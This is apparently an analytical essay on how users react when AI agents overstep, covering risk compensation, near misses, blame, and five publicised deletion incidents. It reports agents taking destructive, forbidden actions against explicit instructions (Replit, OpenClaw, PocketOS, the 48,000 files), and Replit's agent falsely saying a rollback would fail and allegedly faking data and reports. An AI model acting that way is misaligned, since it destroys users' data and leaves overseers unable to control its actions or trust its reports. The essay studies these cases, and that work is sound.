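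A better test would compare how many known oversteps new and experienced users notice. In the nearest evidence, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience using AI agents were no better at catching silent defects. Skill in Python did seem to help. Beginners caught 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven people. If this holds more widely, long experience with an agent does not make up for a poor understanding of its work.

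Some of the rise in auto-approve may have causes other than declining vigilance. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users who wanted to give it more autonomy had to change a setting, and some may have taken a while to do it. The mix of users also changes as the session count rises. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the figures. People who use the agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approve from the start, and anyone who gave up on it after an overstep is missing from the data for later sessions.

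Averages by experience can't show how users react to an incident. Suppose every user experiences one overstep at a random point in their first 750 sessions, then turns off auto-approve for the next ten sessions. At any point on the curve, only about 1.3% of users would be in this cautious period, so an auto-approve rate that would otherwise be 30% would drop to 29.6%. The curve would barely change even though every user had reacted strongly.

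To measure the reaction, researchers would have to compare each user's sessions before and after the overstep, for example the 20 before and the 100 after. They could track auto-approve use, interruptions and the tasks delegated, and compare any changes with those among similar users who had no overstep. They would also have to include people who stopped using the agent. Anthropic's published figures don't record when oversteps happened, so researchers can't use them for this analysis.

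## Do safeguards and lucky escapes make users take more risk?

A user who doesn't want to keep checking an agent's work can install a safeguard instead. If the mailbox owner backs up her mail every night, she can reverse an unwanted deletion in a few minutes rather than lose a year of letters. But she may then stop reading the assistant's plans, or hand it jobs she used to do herself. This would be risk compensation, which means behaving less cautiously because a safeguard makes the activity feel safer. In a lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund describes the idea as people "using up" the extra safety through riskier actions.

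Most of the evidence comes from studies of road traffic. Researchers in that field agree that drivers sometimes react to safety measures, but they have argued for fifty years about how much of the benefit this reaction cancels.

### Full and partial offsetting

Suppose a safeguard cuts the expected loss from each risky action by a share s, and the person responds by taking k times as many of these actions. The total expected loss is then k × (1 − s) times what it was before, so the safeguard's benefit disappears when k reaches 1/(1 − s). If a backup recovers 90% of what the assistant wrongly deletes, the mailbox owner would have to expose ten times as much mail to deletion before her expected loss returned to its original level. A smaller increase would offset only part of the backup's benefit, while a larger one would leave her worse off than before.

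The psychologist Gerald Wilde holds that people offset all of the added safety. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by being careful. When they notice that an activity has become safer than their target, they take more risk until the two match again. In *Accident Models: Risk Homeostasis* (2011), he compares this to a thermostat bringing a room back to the set temperature. By this reasoning, if a new cigarette were half as deadly, smokers who held back only for their health would smoke twice as many.

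The theory also predicts that extra caution will fade if people find they have overestimated a danger. Wilde's example is the switch from driving on the left to the right in Sweden and Iceland. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend once road users discovered the roads were less dangerous than they had feared.

Wilde's claim is about accidents per hour on the road or per head of population. He accepts that accidents per kilometre fell greatly during the twentieth century, but argues that people used the improvement to travel further and faster. Even if he were right, the safer roads would have been worth building, because people got more travel for the same risk. The choice of measure also matters for agents. A user who delegates five times as many tasks after installing a backup may suffer as many losses per month as before, but only a fifth as many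 per task.

### Car safety rules and seat belts

The economist Sam Peltzman started the modern argument with *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). In the 1960s the US government had made several safety features compulsory in new cars, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman compared trends in road deaths with economic and other variables, and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths overall. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman's conclusion as being that more deaths outside the car offset the reduction in deaths inside it.

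That result has not held up well. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

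Seat-belt laws are a better test because US states introduced them at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without a law in the same year. If belts make drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced total traffic deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks. But the reduction was much smaller than the estimate the government's road safety agency was using.

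Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data from 1997 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. The main estimates showed no rise in deaths among people outside vehicles. A few alternative estimates did, including three of the four that gave more weight to populous states and looked at states upgrading from a weaker law. Some drivers may therefore have become less careful, but the fall in occupant deaths lasted for years, which is hard to reconcile with riskier driving cancelling the laws' whole benefit. That fall also contradicts Wilde, who cites earlier work as showing that belt laws hadn't reduced death rates.

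### Anti-lock brakes

The best-known evidence for compensation comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can brake hard and still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's theory in Munich by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes. Random assignment matters because people who choose to buy safer cars may be unusually careful drivers, or unusually fast ones.

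The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. According to Wilde, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents, and their drivers were more careless. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

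Ordinary drivers seem to react less. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002), 12 people in Ohio drove instrumented cars for a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without. The researchers told them only that the study was testing data-collection equipment. The brakes made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, following distance or overtaking. Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a modest effect, although the same measurements detected differences between younger and older drivers. The participants were also long-distance commuters who drove mostly on fast roads, where they rarely needed to brake hard.

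In a larger roadside study, drivers didn't know they were being watched. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways and used number plates to identify cars with antilock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

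In a test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford that both of these reports describe, 20 people heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and then practised emergency stops for half an hour. Afterwards, they drove faster than people with standard brakes. Another 20 heard the same explanation but did not practise, and their speeds were not significantly higher.

The Munich taxi drivers had time to learn what the new brakes could do, because they drove all day, and a reason to exploit them, because they earned more if they finished trips sooner. The result therefore doesn't show that people in general will take enough extra risk to cancel out any safety improvement.

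### When users are likely to compensate

People can only respond to a safeguard they notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't. In a national telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues cite, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their vehicle had anti-lock brakes, so those drivers could hardly have been relying on them.

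People also need a motive to take more risk. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used a year of national records from Israel and found that three safety systems were associated with more speeding tickets. The link appeared only among cases with parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign of a general tendency to break rules. The data can't show that the systems caused the speeding, but they suggest that a safeguard mostly changes the behaviour of people who already wanted to take the risk.

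Finally, the person must be able to adjust how much risk they take. Drivers can easily change their speed or following distance, and users of agents can easily change a permission or skip a check.

Agent users nearly always have a motive to take more risk, because responding to prompts and checking the agent's work take time. The common safeguards differ more in how visible they are and in which precautions a user can relax.

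| Safeguard | When the user notices it | What she may relax |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | When she sets it up or restores something | Reading plans; withholding permission to delete |
| Undo | Whenever the option appears after an action | Looking before she approves |
| Isolated environment | When she chooses it or the agent reaches its limits | Approving each action; avoiding bypass mode |
| Automated review | Mostly when it blocks something | Giving precise instructions; reading the log |

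A backup that an employer runs in the background is like the shatterproof windscreen. It protects the mailbox owner without tempting her to act differently, at least until she first needs it. An undo button is at the other extreme, because it appears after every action and reminds her each time that the action can be reversed.

Unlike better brakes, undo and backups only help a user who discovers the overstep in time. If the backup keeps old copies for 30 days and the owner checks her mail less carefully because of it, she might not notice that the landlord's letters are missing until the third month. Her relaxed checking would make the backup less effective. Her estimate that it recovers 90% of losses would be too high, because she assumed she would keep checking as carefully as before.

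Paying less attention to an agent in an isolated environment doesn't weaken the environment's limits, but it is dangerous if the user misjudges where those limits are. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive even though it was working in a confined environment. If the confinement was complete, the request threatened nothing outside it, but a user accustomed to approving everything there would have been relying on that.

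Automated review doesn't routinely prompt users, and many people use it only because it is the default, so they may not think about it enough to take more risk because of it. Its notices about blocked actions could draw their attention to it. A user who reads "deletion blocked" may decide she can safely write vaguer instructions. She could equally conclude that her agent is trying to delete things, and write stricter ones.

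### Attention in partly automated cars

Partly automated cars resemble AI agents more closely than brakes do, because the driver hands over most of the work but must still supervise it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, has measured how drivers' attention changes as they get used to these systems.

In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Half had a Volvo that could keep its distance from other traffic and stay in its lane. At first, they were about as attentive with the system on as when driving by hand. After a month with the system, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

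In another study, reported by the Institute in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. The car gave escalating warnings when it detected that the driver was inattentive. Drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also became more likely to look away or take their hands off the wheel between warnings. A user who has learned to click "allow" before a prompt holds up the work has adapted in a similar way, by responding to the safeguard without necessarily monitoring the agent.

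These studies don't isolate risk compensation. Drivers may relax because they feel protected, because they have learned from weeks of smooth driving that the system is reliable, or because supervising a machine is dull. The volunteers in the 2021 study behaved much like manual drivers when they first got their cars, so a test lasting an afternoon could miss most of the change.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late recovery. For example, the owner has a near miss if the assistant permanently deletes the landlord's letters but she finds them all in last night's backup. She learns that the assistant will delete mail without permission, and she suffers almost no harm.

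People often draw the wrong lesson from a lucky escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a dust storm threatened. Those who learned that the rover had already come through storms undamaged were more likely to take the risk. Everyone knew the odds of damage, so the earlier escapes shouldn't have changed the decision, but they apparently made the danger feel smaller.

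The effect of a lucky escape depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that *didn't* happen took it as a sign of resilience and were less likely to protect themselves next time. When the description showed that a disaster had *almost* happened, people saw their vulnerability and took more precautions.

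The mailbox owner could describe what happened in two ways, both true. In the resilient reading, the backup worked and she has nothing to worry about. In the vulnerable reading, her assistant destroyed a year of emails, and she still has them only because the backup ran the night before. A message that reads "600 emails restored" will probably encourage the resilient reading, while a log entry that reads "600 emails permanently deleted without permission" will probably encourage the vulnerable one.

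A recovery from backup gives the user new information, unlike the rover's earlier escapes. The overstep still doubles her estimate of the risk, from 0.33% to 0.66% per task, but the successful recovery should also make her more confident in the backup.

Suppose she had never tested the backup and gave it an even chance of working, with a weak Beta(1, 1) prior. After one success, her estimate of the chance that it will fail drops from 1/2 to 1/3. With letters worth $300, her expected loss per task, allowing for possible recovery, was 0.33% × 1/2 × $300, or $0.50. It is now 0.66% × 1/3 × $300, or about $0.66. She should therefore be somewhat more careful than before, even though the backup has just worked. If she had already been confident in the backup, she would have learned less about it from the recovery and would have a stronger reason to be more careful.

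A near miss can also be a good reason to relax a little. A user with the firmer prior of Beta(5, 495) raises her estimate of the chance of an overstep only from 0.71% to 0.86%. With the same doubts about the backup, her expected loss falls from $1.07 to $0.86, because she learned more from the incident about the backup than about the assistant. A researcher who sees a user loosen her settings after a near miss therefore can't assume that the effect Dillon and Tinsley found is the cause.

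All of this holds only if the recovery was more than luck. If the owner makes backups by hand every few months and happened to make one the day before, the rescue is very little evidence that recovery will be possible next time.

### Looser permissions as a sound response

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated either risk compensation or the near-miss effect among users of AI agents. The closest evidence is self-reported. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said so when safeguards limited risky actions. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants who had written their own rules in advance blocked fewer oversteps than those who relied on approvals or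 automated review. They may have felt protected by their rules, or the rules may have missed the oversteps.

The change in behaviour that survey respondents described may be sensible. A safeguard that reduces the loss from an overstep also reduces the value of checking for one. After the deletion, a check was worth about $1.00 per task to the mailbox owner and cost her $0.75. If she then adds a reliable backup that recovers 90% of losses, the same check prevents only about $0.10 of loss, so she should stop checking. Her expected loss is then about $0.20 per task, compared with $1.00 when she was checking without a backup.

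An isolated environment can justify even looser settings. If the assistant is working on a copy of a user's mailbox, an unwanted deletion does almost no harm, and a prompt before every deletion would waste her time. She can instead review changes before they are applied to the real mailbox.

She makes a mistake if she also becomes less careful with actions the safeguard doesn't cover. A backup can't retrieve an email the assistant has already sent to her landlord. Suppose an unwanted email is as likely as an unwanted deletion and would also cost her $300, and that checking a draft works as well as checking a plan. The table gives her costs for one task that could involve deleting mail and one that could involve sending it.

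| What she does | Expected loss | Time spent checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, checks both tasks | $2.00 | $1.50 | $3.50 |
| Backup, checks neither | $2.20 | $0 | $2.20 |
| Backup, checks only the sending task | $1.20 | $0.75 | $1.95 |

If she stops checking altogether, her expected loss rises from $2.00 to $2.20, so her behaviour more than cancels the backup's safety benefit. Counting the time she saves, she is still better off than before she had the backup, but she would do better to keep reading the drafts. The case for reading them is much stronger when someone else bears the loss, as when the email reveals a colleague's private details, because her saved time doesn't compensate the colleague.

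### What would show net harm

To show that a safeguard does harm, an experiment would have to compare the total losses of people who had it with those of people who didn't. The totals would have to include everything still lost after recovery, including losses the safeguard couldn't prevent. Finding that people with a backup approve more deletions would show only that they had responded to the backup.

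Researchers could separate a backup's engineering benefit from its effect on behaviour by randomly assigning users to three groups: one with no backup, one with a backup they haven't been told about, and one with a backup they know about. Suppose the average losses were $100, $20 and $36 respectively. The backup would have saved $80 if users had behaved as before, but their change in behaviour added $16 in losses, offsetting 20% of the gain. Risk homeostasis predicts an offset of 100% in the long run, and an offset above 100% would mean the backup caused net harm.

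Since real oversteps are rare, the researchers would have to plant some that the safeguard covers and some that it doesn't. Participants would need a reason to finish quickly, their own money at stake and enough practice to learn what the safeguard can do, as the taxi drivers had. The study should run for weeks, because drivers' attention slipped slowly in the partly automated cars.

The same set-up could test near misses. After a planted deletion, some participants would lose their files and others would get them back from a backup, while a comparison group would see no deletion. All participants would be told how often the agent oversteps and how often the backup works, with the same figures for everyone, so the recovery would give them no new information. If the people who got their files back then gave the agent more freedom than the comparison group did, the near miss would be the likely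 cause. Varying the wording of the recovery message would show whether reminding people how close they came to losing their files is enough to prevent the increase in freedom.

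## What happened after publicised incidents, and who was blamed?

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but some users have publicly described how an agent deleted their real data. Five cases between July 2025 and November 2026 drew wide attention. The users gave detailed accounts of the deletions, and often of who was at fault, but said very little about what they changed afterwards.

### A code freeze and an inbox

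Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. He spent nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts and then told the agent to "freeze" the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had also told it not to change any code without permission, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports. The agent deleted the live database despite these instructions.

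The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the deletion would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data by hand, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Either way, the agent was wrong, and a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

Lemkin blamed the product. In posts quoted by NDTV, he accused it of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and wrote, "I will never trust Replit again." In another post he accepted that every tool has flaws, but The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use this one for live systems "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

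Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. That weekend the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an app could no longer reach the app's customer data. Fortune also reports a better rollback system and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss the work with the agent without putting live code at risk. Lemkin had tried to get the same protection by instructing the agent, but users can now select it as a setting.

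The second case involved an expert, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research (work to make AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails. She had tried the same arrangement on a low-stakes test inbox for weeks without trouble.

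Yue saw the deletions happening and ordered the agent to stop. Her screenshots, described by Krebs on Security (2026), show her pleading with it by instant message. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* links the failure to "compaction", in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more. The condensed version may have left out her instruction, which can also happen to a limit typed into Claude Code. Her test inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction. If so, weeks of clean results there were little evidence of how the agent would handle her real inbox.

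Yue's post about the incident began "Nothing humbles you like", which suggests she blamed herself at least in part. Fortune (2026) writes that for one day she was the most talked about person at Meta, "for being caught out".

### A company's database

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of a live system. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command destroyed both in about nine seconds.

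When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions without permission, and added, "you never asked me to delete anything". Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage and says the company got its data back two days later. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, also reports that the data was restored. Until then, PocketOS rebuilt what it could by hand.

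Crane published the agent's confession but put more of the blame on the systems around the agent. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he objected that Railway let one command wipe a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on that same volume. He also objected that access tokens had broad permissions, which let the agent cross from the test system to the live one. Railway had also been encouraging customers to use coding agents. Crane wrote that this "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API" but about an industry connecting agents to live systems too quickly.

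The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to the live system. The two versions are compatible if someone at PocketOS created the token without realising how much it could do. One reporter, Mallett, wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model, so some readers may have blamed Anthropic for how Cursor worked.

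### Forty-eight thousand files and a year of notes

In September 2026 a developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-option prices. The agent was supposed to copy the files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It finished ten of eleven tasks without trouble, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

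Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror because an existing script couldn't update it in place. The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another location on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there too. Of the 55,550 files it removed, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the live project. Nobody has independently confirmed those numbers.

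The script deleted more than 500 files a second and ran for 103 seconds. It had already finished when the agent wrote "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something".

The developer had authorised the agent to delete the mirror but not the originals, so this was an overstep, although its immediate cause was a programming error. A clearer instruction would hardly have helped, because the agent had apparently misjudged which files its script would affect.

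The script also damaged the project's local Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, which became the main subject of more than 1,400 replies on Reddit. According to a bot's summary of the discussion, commenters harshly criticised the developer for neglecting basic practice. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also describes developers criticising the missing backup.

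On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude restored everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files, and published the story as a warning. The model and app he used haven't been disclosed, so it isn't clear whether the agent misread the request or a fault in its file tools caused the deletion.

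### What happened next

| Case | What the user got back | Whom the user blamed | What the user changed | Later use of agents | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The database | Replit | Not reported | Not reported | Separate databases, better rollback, planning-only mode |
| OpenClaw | Not reported | Herself, at least partly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
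| PocketOS | The database | Mainly Railway and the wider industry | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 48,000 files | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Law notes | All the files | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

"Not reported" means not reported in the accounts discussed above, and the people and companies involved may have said more elsewhere. Still, the missing details matter most for this subject because they concern whether and how users changed what they delegated. Lemkin's vow never to trust Replit again comes closest to describing such a change, but it is a statement about trust made on the day he announced the loss.

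In a lesser-known case from May 2026, a Cursor agent asked to synchronise a code repository deleted large parts of a live Windows server. The user reported it on the company's forum in a post titled *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, and answered "Sometimes" to the standard question of whether the problem stopped them from using Cursor. This is only a hint about later use, because the question is meant for ordinary software bugs and the answer may describe whether the program still works rather than whether the user still wants it.

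### How people share out the blame

The commenters who criticised the developer for having no backup were following a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

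One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators left a valve open because a light on the control panel made it seem closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early explanations stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel was misleading.

The idea applies only where the person had limited control. The developer whose files disappeared could not have stopped the script in 103 seconds, so blaming him for failing to intervene would make him a crumple zone. But most commenters criticised him for not keeping a remote copy, which he could have done.

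In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would.

The reaction to the 48,000 files looks similar. The agent had broken an explicit instruction and the developer had skipped a precaution, and the discussion focused on the developer. But forum comments are a poor measure of blame, because they were addressed to someone who could act on them. A person who thought the agent was mostly at fault could still usefully advise the developer to keep a remote copy.

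Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024) that observers held people more responsible for an AI's error if those people could in theory have taken over, even when they had no time or ability to do so. A stop button could likewise increase the blame on people who use agents. Yue tried to stop her agent and failed. If an agent had a working stop command, the next victim would look more careless, even if the deletion took only nine seconds.

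People involved in a failure may judge it differently from those who hear about it. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Self-Interest Bias*, found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. That fits Lemkin and Crane, who blamed products and vendors, and the strangers who blamed the developer without a backup. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online community for AI practitioners and machine learning engineers, is an exception. He was moving one website onto the same infrastructure as another when Claude Code deleted everything a configuration file tracked. TheBlaze quotes him as saying, "I was overly reliant on my Claude Code agent."

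Sometimes the user deserves the blame, even for something the instructions never mentioned. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12–16% were honest when they could instead delegate the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. The experiment didn't measure how others judged the delegators, but it shows that people can use a vague request to get a result they would rather not ask for. None of the five people above had anything to gain from the deletions, so there is no similar reason to suspect them.

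Four of the five agents admitted what they had done or which instructions they had broken, and several headlines led with the admission. A statement such as "I decided to do it on my own" encourages readers to blame the agent and focus less on the company that let one command delete the backups. Such statements are also weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of why it acted. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be recovered.

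### From blame to a new setting

Whom users blame may decide what they do next. The psychologist Bernard Weiner set out the best-known theory of this link in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985). In his theory, people look for the cause of a failure and judge whether it lies in themselves, whether it will last, and whether anyone could have controlled it. They expect another failure if the cause seems lasting. They feel angry if someone else could have controlled it, and guilty if they could have controlled it themselves.

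Weiner developed the theory mainly from success and failure in achievement, such as a student's explanation for a bad mark. A student who blames a lack of effort has a reason to study harder, and one who blames a lack of ability may give up. The same reasoning gives a set of predictions for the owner of the mailbox:

| What she blames for the lost letters | Does she expect it to persist? | Likely response |
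|---|---|---|
| Her own vague request | Only until she rewrites it | Rewrite the instruction |
| An agent that ignores clear limits | Yes, at least until an update | Cut its permissions or switch product |
| The lack of a backup | Yes, until she adds one | Add a backup |
| A default setting she didn't know about | Yes, until someone changes it | Change the setting and complain to the vendor |
| Bad luck | No | Carry on |

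The value of a check can depend heavily on whether the cause of the mistake will persist. In the earlier calculations, a check was worth about $1 if the owner treated the deletion as one more entry in her tally, and $67 if it pointed to a lasting fault. Two owners who lost the same letters could therefore respond very differently, each in line with what they believe about the cause.

A wrong explanation of why an agent overstepped leads to a remedy that doesn't work. Lemkin, Yue and the developer with the 48,000 files all gave explicit instructions that ruled out what their agents did, and Crane's agent had a rule against destructive actions. Any of them who blamed their own wording and wrote a sterner version would have been relying again on the kind of limit that had just failed. New instructions were the most common remedy among the experienced users in Mittal and colleagues' survey, but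 they are a poor response to an agent that has disregarded clear ones.

The link between blame and response is weaker than the table suggests, because a remedy need not match the cause. A backup protects the mailbox owner from bad instructions, a faulty agent and her own mistakes, so she may decide it is her easiest protection even if she blames the assistant entirely. She may also blame the product but keep using it because she has years of work in it.

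No study appears to have tested whether who or what users blame for an agent's overstep predicts what they change. Mittal and colleagues found that people turned to permissions after failures involving autonomy, but sorted the remedies by the kind of failure, not by the cause users blamed. The closest test comes from consumer research. Folkes (1984), in *Consumer Reactions to Product Failure*, found that people who expected the cause of a fault to persist tended to want a refund rather than a replacement, and that people were more likely to think they were owed redress when the fault lay with the company. Asking for a refund is something like leaving an agent for good, and accepting a replacement is like returning after an update. The comparison is limited because users may wonder whether their own instructions caused an agent's overstep, while buyers of a faulty product seldom have that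 doubt.

An experiment could answer the question fairly cheaply. Every participant would lose the same files to the same agent. One group would learn that their request had been ambiguous, another that the agent had ignored a clear limit, and a third that the files had been recoverable until a backup setting expired. All of them would then configure the agent for another task with their own money at stake. If Weiner's theory applies here, the three groups should change different things.

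### Is it fair to blame the user?

Some products make it easy for an agent to overstep. Railway accepted a single command that destroyed a database and its backups, and Replit's agent could reach live data from a development task. Neither Crane nor Lemkin had designed those arrangements. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which would limit what commands can reach, runs on Windows only if the user also installs WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows. A user who accepts the setup a product provides has some reason to expect that one mistake won't destroy everything.

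In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed asking who could have avoided an accident most cheaply. By that standard, Replit bears most of the responsibility for Lemkin's loss. It could start separating all its customers' databases over a weekend, while each customer would have had to discover the danger alone. Much the same applies to backups stored on the volume they are meant to protect. The remote copy of the 48,000 files is different, because a developer can set one up in minutes and most already know they should.

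Defenders of the vendors can reply that users chose their settings. People who switch off permission prompts get faster work in return, and usually see a warning first. The user whose Windows server lost its files had been running the agent with administrator rights. According to the forum report, a simple request "should never be capable of" such damage, but those rights made it possible. On this view, someone who benefits from a loose setting should accept the occasional loss, as an investor does.

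That reply is strong when the user understood the choice, but it covers only the risks that the setting makes clear. Someone who turns on "accept edits" in Claude Code, for example, may not have meant to accept deletions. Yue had chosen caution, but the agent did not follow that choice. The reply also can't justify harm to people who made no choice. The rental firms that lost access to their bookings had never picked an agent, a token or a hosting company, and it would make little difference to them whether PocketOS, Cursor or Railway was most at fault.

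Blame can also be shared without being divided into fixed portions. Railway should have asked for confirmation, and PocketOS would have been wise to keep a backup somewhere else. Either precaution would have prevented the loss, so each party can truthfully point to what the other failed to do. Users can help avoid a second loss by fixing what they control, even if they were not at fault for the first.

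### Why these cases can't be counted

The public anger and embarrassment in the five cases may not be typical of how people react to an overstep, since we know about these cases only because the users published them and other people passed them on. Suppose 10,000 users experience an overstep. Of these, 1,000 are furious, and one in 100 of them posts about it. The other 9,000 quietly change a setting, and one in 10,000 of them posts. There would be about ten furious posts for every calm one, even though 90% of the users were calm.

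The people in these cases are unusual too. Lemkin and Crane are founders, Yue works on AI safety, and Baude is a law professor. Their stories were newsworthy partly because of who they are. Replit's chief executive replied to Lemkin publicly and promised him a refund. Customers without an audience might get neither, which could affect whether they stay.

All five cases are deletions, which are easy to notice. If an agent shares a folder too widely or emails the wrong person, the mistake may go unnoticed for months and never attract press coverage. Users may respond differently to those oversteps, since a backup can't undo them.

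The last problem is that these accounts date from soon after the incident. Crane published his the day after the deletion, and the Reddit discussion had mostly ended within a week. Reporters seldom return three months later to ask which permissions a user has restored. Someone who gave up agents in July and went back to them in October would appear in the public record only as having given them up.

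## Do approval prompts, automated review or standing rules stop the next overstep?

Users who tighten an agent's permissions after an overstep can approve each action themselves, have a second model review the actions, or write rules in advance. Experiments in 2026 measured how many oversteps each method stops. When asked to approve each action, people in the largest experiment refused only about one dangerous command in seven.

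### One deletion under three settings

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes oversteps adapted from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

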